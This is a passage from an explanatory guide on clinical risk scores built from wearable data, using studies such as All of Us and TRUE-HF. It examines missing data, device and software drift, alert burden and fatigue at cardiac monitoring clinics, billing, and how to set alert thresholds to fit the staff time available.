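Clinics already hold health records, so wearable data has to improve on what a model can predict from the record alone. In *Beyond the Clinic*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured this improvement for ten conditions, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme in which some participants share Fitbit data as well as health records. For each condition, they trained models to distinguish people about to receive a first diagnosis from people who were not.

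Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person who gets the diagnosis higher than one who does not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table compares the better of two record-only models with the best model that also used Fitbit data.

| New diagnosis | Record alone | Record and Fitbit | Gain in points (hundredths) |
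|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.751 | 0.873 | 12.2 |
| High blood cholesterol or fats | 0.691 | 0.808 | 11.7 |
| Acid reflux disease | 0.669 | 0.785 | 11.6 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.680 | 0.794 | 11.4 |
| Obesity | 0.694 | 0.805 | 11.1 |
| High blood pressure | 0.722 | 0.829 | 10.7 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.746 | 0.816 | 7.0 |
| Major depression | 0.767 | 0.825 | 5.8 |
| Generalised anxiety | 0.792 | 0.848 | 5.6 |
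| Heart failure | 0.862 | 0.881 | 1.9 |

The average gain was 8.9 points, which is large for a single new source of data. Simple summaries of the Fitbit data, such as averages and trends, did better than a general-purpose AI model for data recorded over time. Clinicians can also understand a summary such as a falling step count more easily than a column of numbers from a neural network.

These gains probably overstate how much the wearable data adds, though. Wang and colleagues chose the best of six combined models for each condition but the best of only two record-only models, which gave the combined approach more chances to do well. They also made each prediction one day before the first sign of the disease in the record. By then, some people may already have felt ill and changed their habits, and a day's notice is of little use for preventing diabetes.

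Adding Fitbit data improved prediction least for heart failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the record already predicted it well and that daily Fitbit data may contain fewer signs of it. A watch could still be useful for the woman in the example. She already has the diagnosis, so her clinic needs to know when her condition is getting worse, which the study did not test.

### TRUE-HF: a daily fitness estimate from a watch

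TRUE-HF (Ted Rogers Understanding Exacerbations of Heart Failure) did test it. For three months, 217 people with heart failure wore an Apple Watch and kept to their usual routines. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026. UHN (2026), the Toronto hospital network that led the research, describes TRUE-HF as the largest study of its kind.

At the start and end of the study, patients took a cardiopulmonary exercise test, exercising as hard as they could while a machine measured their oxygen use. The highest value, called peak oxygen uptake, is a standard measure of how well the heart and lungs work together. Patients can't take this test every day, so the researchers built an AI model to estimate the result daily from the watch's heart rate, activity and blood oxygen data. According to UHN's *Smartwatches for Heart Health*, they trained the model on 154 of the patients and validated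 it on the other 63.

The estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the exercise test results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A correlation across patients can be high simply because some are much fitter than others, so it does not by itself show that the model tracks changes in one patient's fitness. The link with later events is better evidence of that. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade news site, reports that each 10% drop in estimated fitness was associated with a 3.62 times higher risk of unplanned care, defined as a hospital admission, an unscheduled clinic visit or intravenous furosemide, a diuretic. Patients reported these events in daily surveys, and the researchers checked them against health records and doctors' notes.

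The events typically came about a week after the drop first appeared. That is close to the lead time of the LINK-HF chest patch, so a clinic would again have to check for alerts every day.

The researchers then tried a modified model on 193 Americans with heart failure from All of Us, who wore Fitbits. Drops in fitness again preceded unplanned care, this time by about three weeks, but the link was much weaker. AcademicJobs' *University of Toronto and UHN Lead Groundbreaking Research on Wearable Technology* gives a hazard ratio of 1.32 for each 10% drop, or a 32% higher risk, compared with 262% higher in Toronto. The different watch, the modified model and the different patients could each explain part of the gap. The threefold figure from Toronto is therefore the wrong one for a vendor to quote for a product that runs on another device.

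A clinic can infer little about how many alerts would be true from even the larger figure, because it is a relative risk. If a patient's ordinary weekly risk of unplanned care were 2%, a risk 3.62 times as high would be about 7%, so about 93 of 100 patients with such a drop would get through the week without unplanned care. A clinic would have to turn the fitness estimate into a calibrated probability before it could set a threshold.

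The study's primary end point was estimating peak oxygen uptake, according to its design paper (Moayedi, Foroutan and colleagues, 2025, *Developments in Digital Wearable in Heart Failure*). Predicting deterioration was a secondary question, and 217 patients followed for three months cannot have had very many events, so the 3.62 is probably imprecise.

The patients did not represent everyone a clinic would monitor. The registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Apple-CPET Ted Rogers Understanding Exacerbations of Heart Failure (TRUE-HF)*, lists a single site and says the study excludes people whose physical disability prevents exercise testing, many of whom would be frail. The researchers also left anyone who wore the watch for fewer than ten days out of the main analysis. Apple supplied 200 phones and watches, helped build the study's app and commented on the manuscript. The researchers are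 looking into patenting the model.

Above all, TRUE-HF did not test whether acting on a drop helps. It was an observational study, and Heather Ross, one of its senior authors, told UHN that intervening when a patient's status changes is a "future goal". *Innovative Advances in Non-Invasive Detection Technologies for Heart Failure*, a 2026 review, found no randomised trial in which monitoring guided by an Apple Watch had reduced heart failure admissions or deaths. According to a registry copy on Syfrah, a follow-up study, TRUE-HF2, began in March 2026 and aims to enrol 360 people at three sites. TrialX's *Ted Rogers Understanding of Exacerbations in Heart Failure 2* describes the study's purpose as checking the predictions prospectively, so it will not show whether treatment based on them works either.

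### "Low risk" and "not enough data"

The ten-day rule was reasonable for research, but a clinic can't exclude a patient who stops wearing the watch. She may have stopped because she is ill. *Next‐Generation Brain Health Monitoring Enabled by Integrated Wearable AI Infrastructure* gives the example of advanced Parkinson's disease, in which patients may be unable to fasten the strap when their medication wears off, so data from their worst hours are the most likely to be missing. In Baroudi and colleagues' study, the children with cancer wore their Fitbits less than any other group.

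Illness can also stop a measurement even when the patient is wearing the watch. Apple's fitness estimate requires outdoor walking, running or hiking on fairly flat ground, a good GPS signal and a heart rate about 30% above its resting value, according to *Accuracy of VO2 max Estimates From Apple Watch Series 10*. A patient too breathless to go out gets no new estimate, and the app may keep showing the last one from when she was well.

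Gaps in the data can become less frequent when a patient gets worse. In *Passive Monitoring for Detecting Hypomanic Symptoms in Bipolar Disorder*, activity data were missing 11.4% of the time when patients had symptoms of elevated mood and 15.1% of the time when their mood was stable. For daily mood ratings, the figures were 7.8% and 24.2%. Developers therefore have to find out what gaps mean in the disease they are working on, and they can give the model hours of wear as a separate input.

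Filling gaps with typical values is riskier. Wang and colleagues replaced any values still missing with the average of their training group, which is common in research. In a clinic, this shortcut can make a patient who sends no data look healthy. If the woman with heart failure leaves her watch off for five days because she feels too ill to wear it, and the software fills in her usual 66 beats a minute, her deviation from baseline is zero and her risk score goes down.

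The system should instead return "not enough data" as a separate result with its own action. At the imaginary clinic, a score might require four valid nights out of the past seven and at least 14 in the baseline period, though nobody has tested these numbers. If a patient falls short for two days, a nurse calls and asks how the patient feels before asking about the watch. The clinician's screen also has to show "not enough data" so that nobody could mistake it for a low score.

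Gaps also lower a tool's real sensitivity. The clinic's model flags 80% of the patients who later go into hospital. If 100 patients go into hospital and 20 of them had no score when it mattered, the model could flag only 80% of the other 80, which is 64 patients, or a sensitivity of 64%. A study that leaves out the unscored patients would still report 80%.

### New software and new watches

Comparing a patient's current readings with a baseline from some weeks ago assumes that the watch has measured the same thing in the same way throughout. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement* by comparing data from 253 Canadian owners in the week before and the week after each major software upgrade.

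Upgrading the watch's operating system from version 7 to 8 raised recorded exercise by 13%, and upgrading from 8 to 9 lowered it by 9%. There was no similar change between the two weeks before the upgrade to version 8, so the owners' habits are unlikely to explain that jump. Recorded exercise also fell by 8% with the upgrade from 6 to 7, but it had risen by 10% the week before, and people may simply have been returning to normal. Switching to a new watch made no overall difference to recorded exercise.

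The owners in the study were fairly affluent and recorded nearly 50 minutes of exercise a day, so the percentages may not hold for people with heart failure, but a clinic would face a similar problem. Owners installed a new version within about a month of its release on average, so many patients' readings would shift in the same few weeks. An upgrade like the one to version 9 would make patients across the clinic seem to be slowing down, while one like the upgrade to version 8 could hide a real decline by adding recorded minutes.

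The system can distinguish the effect of a software update from illness because an update shifts many patients' readings at once. It can store the software version with every reading, compare patients' readings before and after each update, and restart or adjust their baselines if the whole group has shifted. It cannot rely on manufacturers to warn of changes. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, a study of a Fitbit in people with heart disease, notes that manufacturers often change their algorithms without telling anyone.

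A model can lose more accuracy when it is moved to a different kind of device than when it is moved to a different hospital. El-Medany and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues of AI models trained on one channel of ordinary hospital ECGs. In another hospital, the models' AUROC fell by less than 0.03. For detecting a weakly pumping heart, AUROC fell from about 0.88 to 0.82 on Apple Watch recordings and to 0.75 on recordings from another portable device. Further training on recordings from each device raised these figures to 0.85 and 0.86, respectively. Before buying a score, a clinic should ask for results from the watch its patients will wear.

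### Patients the data leave out

Many patients will not own a watch. El-Medany and colleagues note that in the United States, owners tend to be younger, richer and better educated, while the people with most to gain are often older and poorer. A clinic that scores only patients who bring their own watch will direct its nurses' time towards the better-off. Lending watches, as TRUE-HF did, removes the cost to patients, but they still need to charge the device, pair it with a phone and keep both up to date.

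A model trained on data from people who already own wearables has few older or poorer patients to learn from. El-Medany and colleagues found that studies of AI-read ECGs seldom report accuracy separately for different groups. They also point out that AI models can pick up features of a hospital ECG that correlate with race. For watches, skin tone is also worth checking, because the optical sensor depends on light passing through the skin.

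A model can have a similar AUROC in every group and still be miscalibrated in one of them. Suppose it gives accurate risks for men but only two-thirds of the true risk for women. A man and a woman who both have an 18% risk would then get scores of 18% and 12%. With an alert threshold of 15%, the clinic would receive an alert only for the man. To find such an error, the developer has to check calibration in each group separately, which requires enough patients and admissions in every group.

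## How much work the data and alerts create

Each time a patient's score crosses the threshold, someone has to look at the data, decide whether the warning is real and record what they did. The alert burden is the number of alerts multiplied by the staff time each one takes. Most of the evidence on it comes from clinics that have monitored implanted heart devices from patients' homes for many years. These devices give cleaner signals than watches, and the clinics have staff trained to read them, so alerts are unlikely to take less time at a clinic that is new to watch data.

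### The steps in handling one alert

A nurse who receives an alert about the woman with heart failure opens the record, judges whether the data are reliable and the change matters, calls the patient, consults a doctor if unsure, and documents what was done. Seiler, Biundo and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of work in *Clinic Time Required for Remote and In-Person Management of Patients*. An observer with a stopwatch spent a week in each of 11 device clinics in the United States and Europe. Reviewing one transmission, a package of data that a device sends to the clinic, involved up to 17 different steps. It took 9.4 to 13.5 minutes of staff time on average, depending on the device and the region. A visit to the clinic took 38 to 51 minutes.

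The table gives approximate times for the main steps. The time for judging a heart tracing comes from *Implantable cardiac monitors*, a study of Biotronik devices. The other times come from Seiler and colleagues, and two of those are differences between averages they reported.

| Step | Staff time | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open and judge one heart tracing | Just over half a minute | Trained reviewers, including the time to switch between patients |
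| Complete the first review, with its administrative work | 9.6 to 13 minutes | Average for all transmissions |
| Call the patient and arrange care | 6 to 13 minutes extra | Difference between transmissions that needed action and those that did not |
| Consult a more senior colleague | 7 to 9 minutes | Average for a second review, when one is needed |
| Document the result | At least 2 minutes | Time saved in clinics whose software helped with record-keeping |

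Judging the data seems to be a small part of the work. Staff spend most of the time logging in, finding the patient's history, writing notes, scheduling and billing. A developer may therefore save them more time by putting the score and the patient's drug list on one screen than by making the graph quicker to read.

These averages assume that 27% of transmissions need action and 8.2% need a second review, figures that Seiler and colleagues took from an earlier study. If only 8% needed action, the average for some devices would fall by more than a minute. Some of the researchers worked for Medtronic, which makes implanted devices and the record-keeping software used in the study. Independent checks are hard to find, but *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (Katapadi, Chelikam and colleagues, 2025) cites another time study with a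 similar figure, about 15 minutes per transmission from one type of device.

Apart from handling alerts, staff answer calls, reconnect devices and look for patients whose data have stopped arriving. Seiler and colleagues estimated that this work takes 17 minutes per patient per year, or 32 hours a week for a clinic with 5,758 patients, the average in their study. They also cite a study in which more than 40% of patients' calls to device clinics were about the monitoring equipment or whether a transmission had arrived. Watches need charging, pairing and updating, so they will probably generate more of these calls than implanted devices do.

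### What implanted-device clinics receive

*Remote monitoring alert burden* (O'Shea, Middeldorp and colleagues, 2020) counted a year of transmissions from 26,713 American patients. Of the 205,804 transmissions, 82,797 were alerts and the rest were scheduled. Only 4.8% of the alerts were urgent. About 45% of patients sent no alerts.

| Device | Patients | Alerts in the year | Alerts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
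| Pacemaker | 12,473 | 25,700 | 2.1 |
| Defibrillator | 9,208 | 15,643 | 1.7 |
| Loop recorder | 5,032 | 41,454 | 8.2 |

A loop recorder is a small device under the skin of the chest that records the heart's rhythm for up to about three years, usually to explain fainting or a stroke. Loop recorders made up 19% of the devices but sent half of the alerts. They are used only to detect abnormal rhythms, so they report anything suspicious. Seiler and colleagues estimated that one patient's loop recorder sends 36 to 39 transmissions a year, which take 6.7 to 8.4 hours of staff time, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 hours for a pacemaker or defibrillator.

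A watch is more like a loop recorder than a pacemaker, because it monitors continuously but gives no treatment. Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, rank wearables below loop recorders for signal quality, and loop recorders below pacemakers and defibrillators.

Many loop recorder alerts are false. According to El-Medany and colleagues, the device may mistake extra heartbeats, electrical noise or a brief loss of signal for atrial fibrillation or a pause in the heartbeat. But true alerts can also create work without telling the clinic anything new. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* followed 172 stroke patients with loop recorders for a median of more than three and a half years. Physicians reviewed 17,742 alarms for atrial fibrillation:

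- 1,121 were false alarms in patients without a diagnosis.
- 48 led to a new diagnosis.
- 16,573 came from patients whose atrial fibrillation the physicians had already diagnosed.

Only about 4% of the alarms before diagnosis were true. The device kept sending alarms after diagnosis, when the condition was already known. The physicians used these later alarms to adjust treatment, but they could have done much of that from an occasional summary.

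Repetition is common with other devices too. In *Data deluge from remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (2023), a monitoring company screened 384,796 transmissions from 32,721 patients before they reached the clinics. It dismissed 57% as redundant or repetitive. Another 30% were routine, and 13% were clinical alerts.

A few patients usually create much of the work. In *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity*, Alexander, Robertson and colleagues (2026) found that 7% of 445 Scottish patients with loop recorders sent more than 90% of the alerts. A clinic with this pattern can save more time by correcting the settings for those roughly 30 patients than by raising the threshold for everyone.

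Patients also send data on their own initiative, often because they feel unwell or want reassurance. These transmissions can account for up to 22% of a clinic's total, and most need no action, according to *Patient-initiated transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. A watch-based service that lets patients share data by pressing a button should plan for this work too.

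### Staff per 1,000 patients

The Heart Rhythm Society (HRS) recommends at least three full-time staff, clinical and administrative together, for every 1,000 patients on remote monitoring. HRS based this ratio on Seiler and colleagues' annual staff hours, which include clinic visits, applied to a typical American mix of devices.

| Device | Patients per 1,000 | Staff hours per patient per year | Total hours per year |
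|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 467 | 2.1 | 981 |
| Defibrillator, including types that also coordinate the heartbeat | 375 | 2.4 | 900 |
| Loop recorder | 157 | 9.3 | 1,460 |

The total is about 3,340 hours a year, or 64 hours a week, which is the work of 1.6 full-time staff. Loop recorders account for 16% of the patients and 44% of the hours. If their share of patients rose to 30%, the clinic would need 2.3 staff. HRS then rounded up to 3.0 to allow for holidays, possible weekend work and tasks such as enrolling patients and reconnecting devices.

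HRS grades the evidence for this number as limited, and the final increase from 2.3 to 3.0 is a judgement. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a clinic in Helsinki uses far fewer staff. On an average day, 3.5 nurses and half a heart-rhythm specialist monitor 3,732 devices, or about 1.1 staff per 1,000. But the analysis excludes loop recorders, and the staffing figure covers only remote work.

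Remote monitoring does not necessarily reduce total work. HRS cites EuroEco, a European trial in which staff spent almost the same time managing patients with home monitoring switched on (176 minutes) as with it switched off (178 minutes). Monitoring replaced some visits, but staff had to review the data. In *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a survey in Australia and New Zealand, clinics estimated that remote monitoring took up about 30% of their workload.

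The figure of three staff per 1,000 is a reasonable but rough starting point for a watch-based service. Staff would save time because they would have no implants to check, but they would have more missing data to follow up.

### Switching off alerts nobody needs

The Helsinki clinic reduced its alerts without AI. In 2023, staff judged whether each alert was clinically relevant and turned off the types that did not matter for that patient. For instance, they turned off atrial fibrillation alerts for patients already diagnosed with the condition and taking an anticoagulant. The devices still stored the episodes, and staff looked at them once a year. When staff could not tell whether an alert mattered, they scheduled another transmission within one to three months, and the same specialist reviewed it.

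Of 2,306 alerts that year, 57% were clinically irrelevant. Between January and December, the alert rate fell by 44%, from 0.07 to 0.04 per device per month. Most of the fall came from alerts that recurred within a month, which fell by 75%, while new alerts fell by 17%. The proportion of alerts that led to a clinic or emergency visit did not change significantly.

The clinic also checked for harm by reviewing the 173 patients who died during the year, and it linked none of the deaths to a change in alert settings. If the clinic had switched off useful alerts, routine transmissions might have turned up more problems as the year went on, but they did not. Still, a one-year study at one hospital with no comparison group could easily miss a rare harm, and Sane and colleagues say longer follow-up is needed.

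A clinic can also begin with few alerts and add more later. *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement* (Varma, 2023) describes a core set of defibrillator alerts for shocks, low batteries and faulty wires. This set produced about one alert per patient per year, and a larger proportion of these alerts needed action.

### Software that sorts alerts

In *Personalized and automated remote monitoring of atrial fibrillation*, Rosier, Mabo and colleagues (2016) reported that their pilot software cut notifications by 84%. It sorted alerts by combining each one with the patient's medical history, which can show, for example, whether the patient already takes an anticoagulant. That may decide whether an episode of atrial fibrillation is urgent. The software classified 1,783 alerts, so an 84% cut would have left about 285 for staff to read.

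Those alerts came from only 60 patients. Rosier and colleagues report that the system preserved patient safety, but the sample is too small to rule out an uncommon and dangerous mistake. The patients also generated about 30 alerts each, far more than the average patient in O'Shea and colleagues' study, so the software had an unusual number of repeats to remove.

Rosier later co-founded Implicity, a company that sells monitoring software. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Algorithm reduces AF alert burden in remote cardiac monitoring* reports that a newer algorithm reduced 67,883 alerts to 9,728 clinically relevant events, a drop of 86%. The median number of alerts per patient fell by only 58%, probably because the software removes the most alerts from the few patients who send the most. Buyers should ask for both the overall reduction and the median reduction per patient.

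Other software analyzes the heart tracing rather than the patient's history. Medtronic's AccuRhythm AI runs on the company's servers and hides atrial fibrillation and pause alerts that it classifies as false. In validation tests, it removed 88% of false atrial fibrillation alerts and kept 99.2% of true ones. For pause alerts, it removed 97% of false ones and kept 100% of true ones. It has had a smaller effect in ordinary clinics.

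Katapadi and colleagues compared 6,109 patients whose loop recorders used the software with 13,211 whose recorders did not. Per 600 patients, clinics received 2,110 non-actionable alerts a year with the software and 5,078 without it, a 58% reduction. The widely quoted saving of 559 staff hours was projected by multiplying the difference in alerts by 11.3 minutes per alert, and nobody timed the staff. The two groups also had different devices, from four manufacturers, and the analysis did not adjust for differences between the patients. Compared with Medtronic's own recorders without the software, the reduction was about 50%. Medtronic paid the journal's open-access fee and employed two of the authors.

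Alexander and colleagues followed the same patients before and after four Scottish hospitals switched on this software. The number of alerts staff had to view fell 41%, from 4,261 to 2,509. But the software removed only 1,007 (29%) of the 3,516 alerts that arrived in the second period. The remaining drop of 745 had some other cause. A shorter second period may explain part of it. The paper reports 12 months of monitoring after the software went live on 25 May 2025, but it was published in April 2026, so either the date is wrong or the second period was shorter than the first. The 29% is the safer estimate because it does not depend on the length of the period.

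AI filtering had an even smaller effect in a study that HMP Global Learning Network describes, reducing alerts by 20% and recorded episodes by 40%. One alert can contain several episodes, so removing a false episode does not always remove the alert.

Filters can also hide true events. *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification* summarises studies of several manufacturers' filters, which kept 95.6% to 99.4% of true episodes of atrial fibrillation or a related fast rhythm. At the lower figure, the software would hide 44 of every 1,000 true episodes. A missed episode may do little harm if the patient has many and the clinic sees the next one. Hiding an alert would matter more for a heart failure score that crosses its threshold only once before an admission.

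### Work created by consumer watches

The clinics above chose which patients to monitor, but watch owners can also bring their alerts to a clinic that never agreed to monitor them. The Apple Heart Study shows how often this may happen. According to *Remote Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring in the Era of Smart Wearables*, it enrolled 419,297 people with no history of atrial fibrillation and offered an ECG patch to anyone whose watch reported an irregular pulse. Notifications went to 0.5% of wearers, or roughly 2,100 people. El-Medany and colleagues report that more than half of the notified participants contacted a healthcare provider and that over a third were advised to have further tests.

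If those proportions held for everyone notified, the watches prompted more than 1,000 contacts and over 700 recommendations for tests. That is only two or three contacts per 1,000 participants. A family doctor with a few hundred patients who own watches might see one because of a notification over a period as long as the study. The work could grow quickly, though, if watches notified wearers about several conditions.

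A Mayo Clinic study examined patients who sought care after an Apple Watch detected an abnormal pulse. El-Medany and colleagues report that most had diagnostic tests, but only a minority received a cardiovascular diagnosis that called for action. This result is compatible with the Apple Heart Study's positive predictive value of 84%, because the two studies measured different outcomes. The 84% is how often a notification matched atrial fibrillation on an ECG patch, among participants who returned one. The Mayo study included only people who sought care, so it does not measure how many watch owners ignored a warning.

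Notifications can also affect patients after the visit. El-Medany and colleagues cite research linking false atrial fibrillation alerts to poorer perceived physical health and less confidence in managing symptoms. Among people who already had atrial fibrillation, those who used wearables checked their rhythm more often, with little benefit. They also worried more about treatment and contacted clinicians more. Anxious people may be more likely to buy a wearable, so such studies cannot show how much of the difference the device caused.

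### How alert fatigue arises

Researchers have two main explanations for why clinicians stop paying attention to alerts. One is overload, where clinicians have more information than they can process. The other is desensitisation, where they learn to disregard an alert after seeing it repeatedly. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, found signs of both when they interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten hospital sites in Australia. The doctors received alerts in the health record about drug interactions, allergies, doses and recommended care.

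Some doctors no longer noticed certain alerts. Others recognised an alert from its title or colour and closed it without reading the rest, and one doctor compared this to playing "whack-a-mole". A third group read their alerts and tried to work out what they meant and how to respond. Only this group consistently described the experience as fatiguing. Doctors who dismissed alerts by habit often felt they were being efficient, even though they could miss something important.

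The interviews suggest several causes that also apply to risk scores:

- **Low predictive value.** When most alerts are false or irrelevant, doctors learn to expect the next one to be as well. Some became suspicious of alerts in general, so one poor alert can damage trust in better ones.
- **Repetition.** Doctors described a "boy who cried wolf" effect. One said that after 20 appearances in a day, an alert's colour or font no longer made any difference.
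- **Bad timing.** A prompt to update a patient's resuscitation plan might appear when the doctor had opened the chart to do something else. Doctors usually closed such prompts at once. Fatigue was also worse on ward rounds, on night shifts and at the end of a shift.
- **Wrong recipient.** Alerts sent to a whole team received less attention because, as one doctor put it, "if it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job". Doctors also clicked through alerts about drugs that a senior colleague had told them to prescribe.

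The doctors objected to large numbers of alerts when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several arrived at once, but few blamed the number alone. Pages, emails, phone calls and WhatsApp messages also competed for their attention. A clinic that adds a risk score should therefore count the messages its staff already receive, including those from outside the health record.

Alert fatigue can also spread between colleagues. New doctors asked colleagues how to respond to alerts and saw them click past the alerts. More experienced doctors reported less fatigue than they had felt earlier in their careers, because they could judge an alert with less effort. It may therefore help to give nurses who are new to risk scores practice with old cases before they handle live alerts.

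Participants had seen missed doses and prescriptions for drugs that patients were allergic to, and they thought alert fatigue could contribute to such errors. The study did not check these accounts against records, and it cannot show how common the problem is because it included only 20 volunteers from urban hospitals. None of them appears to have used AI-based alerts. Newton and colleagues warn that more accurate AI alerts might instead lead busy doctors to accept them automatically.

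### Why override rates mislead

Hospitals usually measure alert fatigue with the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without following them. Some also record how long an alert stays open, on the theory that a tired clinician closes it faster.

The override rate can be the same for a nurse who judges every alert correctly and one who dismisses alerts without reading them. In the imaginary clinic described earlier, 80 of the 215 alerts in 30 days are true and 135 are false. A nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss only the 135 false alerts, giving an override rate of 63%. A nurse who dismissed 135 alerts at random would have the same rate, but would miss about 50 of the 80 patients who go on to be admitted.

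Response times are just as ambiguous. Newton and colleagues point out that a quick dismissal may reflect fatigue or skilled recognition, while a slow one may reflect careful thought or a confusing alert. Some doctors valued alerts they nearly always dismissed. One was grateful for warnings about discharge drugs because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor would be legally responsible.

Newton and colleagues recommend asking clinicians about their experience as well as measuring their behaviour. A clinic using a risk score can also check what happened to the patients whose alerts staff dismissed. If 5% of those patients go into hospital within 30 days, the staff are probably dismissing the right alerts. If 37% do, the same as for alerts overall at the imaginary clinic, the staff's choices are no better than chance.

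### Evidence on burnout

The link between patient-generated data and burnout is plausible but poorly tested. HRS says that remote monitoring creates a lot of "invisible work", and clinics without enough staff or formal policies for it see job dissatisfaction, burnout and high turnover. HRS bases this on reports from implanted-device clinics, not on a comparison of burnout before and after the data began to arrive.

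The junior doctors in Newton and colleagues' study said that alerts caused frustration and guilt and could add to burnout alongside other pressures. But the study also suggests that dismissing alerts quickly may protect doctors from burnout by sparing them mental effort. If so, requiring staff to read every alert in full could reduce missed warnings but also exhaust them. The study did not cover clinicians who receive scores from consumer watches, so a clinic introducing such scores would do well to survey its staff beforehand and again a few months later.

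### How review time is paid for

Medicare, the US public insurer mainly for people aged 65 and over, pays for remote monitoring by the month rather than by the alert. Under its 2026 rules, a practice can bill for supplying a device that sends data on at least two days in a 30-day period. It can bill separately for staff time that totals at least 10 minutes in a calendar month and includes at least one live conversation with the patient or a carer. Before 2026, the minimums were 16 days of data and 20 minutes of staff time.

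Under these rules, a practice can bill for the 12 minutes a nurse spends on an alert if she spends part of that time talking to the patient, but not if the alert is false and she has no reason to call the patient that month. Katapadi and colleagues put the average cost of staff at $52.71 an hour, so an alert that takes 11.3 minutes and leads to no action costs the clinic about $10.

Implanted devices have their own billing codes, which pay for a monitoring period of 30 or 90 days regardless of how many alerts arrive. HRS recommends that insurers also account for work such as sorting frequent transmissions and coordinating care between clinics.

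Many devices qualify for the general remote monitoring codes, but Advisory Board's *Charted* reports that only 10% of US physicians in the AMA survey had billed them. The codes exclude most consumer watches, so a clinic that scores data from patients' own watches will usually have to pay for the review out of its general budget.

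## Setting the alert threshold to fit the staff time available

A clinic that pays for reviewing watch data out of its general budget has a fixed number of staff hours for the work. The threshold largely determines how many of those hours the alerts take up, and the clinic can estimate that number before it buys a score.

### Calculating a day's work

An imaginary clinic has 1,000 patients, who have 200 deteriorations a year in total. A model scores every patient once a day. An alert counts as true if the patient deteriorates within the next ten days, and false otherwise. Ten days is within the range of warning times that Boyce and Prybutok give for COPD flare-ups.

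Each day, the score flags 80% of the patients who are in a ten-day warning window and 2% of those who are not. Each alert takes 15 minutes of staff time, which is close to the figure from time studies at implanted-device clinics.

1. Patients in a window: 200 deteriorations × 10 days / 365 = 5.5 on an average day.
2. True alerts: 5.5 × 0.80 = 4.4 a day.
3. False alerts: the other 994.5 patients × 0.02 = 19.9 a day.
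4. All alerts: 4.4 + 19.9 = 24.3 a day.
5. Positive predictive value: 4.4 / 24.3 = 18%.
6. Staff time: 24.3 × 15 minutes = about six hours a day.

The table repeats the calculation for two other cases. "Noisier data" shows what might happen if patients wore a less reliable watch. "Higher threshold" uses the original score with a stricter cut-off.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share true | Staff time a day |
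|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 98% | 4.4 | 19.9 | 18% | 6.1 hours |
| Noisier data | 80% | 95% | 4.4 | 49.7 | 8% | 13.5 hours |
| Higher threshold | 60% | 99.5% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 40% | 2.1 hours |

A drop of three percentage points in specificity more than doubles the work without finding any more patients. The higher threshold cuts the work by two-thirds, but on an average day it misses 2.2 of the 5.5 patients in a window, instead of 1.1.

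Almost all the time staff spend reviewing alerts goes to patients who are well. If the clinic had 100 deteriorations a year instead of 200, the original threshold would still produce 22 alerts a day, and only 10% of them would be true. A clinic with healthier patients than the developer's therefore saves little staff time, and a much smaller share of its alerts are true.

The share of alerts that are true also depends on the window, which is how long before an event an alert can come and still count as true. At the same sensitivity and specificity, 13% of alerts would be true with a window of 6.5 days (the median lead time of the LINK-HF chest patch) and 43% with a window of 34 days (HeartLogic's median). A buyer comparing two products should check which window each maker uses.

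These figures are averages. By chance alone, the original setting would produce between about 15 and 34 alerts on most days, so a clinic with exactly six hours of staff time a day would fall behind on nearly half of days. If nobody works at weekends, about 73 alerts, or 18 hours of work, will be waiting on Monday morning.

### Why daily scoring multiplies false alarms

A specificity of 98% means that 2% of stable patients get a false alert each time the model runs. Running it daily for a year produces about seven false alerts per stable patient, or 7,300 for every 1,000 stable patients. If false alerts occur at random, a stable patient has a 45% chance of at least one in 30 days (1 − 0.98³⁰). The 85% specificity in this guide's first example covered a whole 30-day period. To match it, a daily score with random errors would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

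Wearable sensors can produce a score far more often than once a day. van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring*, simulated alarms from sensors worn by 46 surgical patients. They used an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs and which nurses normally calculate a few times a day. The score raised 1.2 to 2 alarms per patient per day when calculated hourly, depending on the threshold. Calculating it every minute increased this to up to 70, partly because each brief rise in a fluctuating score counted as a new alarm.

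*Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device* found a similar problem with frequent wearable readings. The National Early Warning Score, a standard hospital score, had a specificity of 22%. The local staff's list of warning signs had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, so it flagged every patient. A threshold that works for three readings a day can be useless when a wearable takes a thousand.

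Scoring patients less often is the simplest remedy. If the imaginary clinic ran its model once a week, it would get 24 alerts a week instead of 24 a day. Every ten-day window would still contain at least one score, but the first could come as late as four days before the deterioration, and most patients would have only one chance of being flagged.

### Suppressing repeat alerts

In the original setting, a patient in a warning window triggers about eight alerts in ten days. The nurse needs only the first one and perhaps a reminder, so the system can pause alerts about a patient for a set time after each one. How much work this saves depends on whether false alerts are spread across many patients or come in runs from the same few. The table shows both extremes for the original setting, with a 14-day pause after each alert.

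| Pattern of false alerts | Alerts a day | Share true | Staff time a day |
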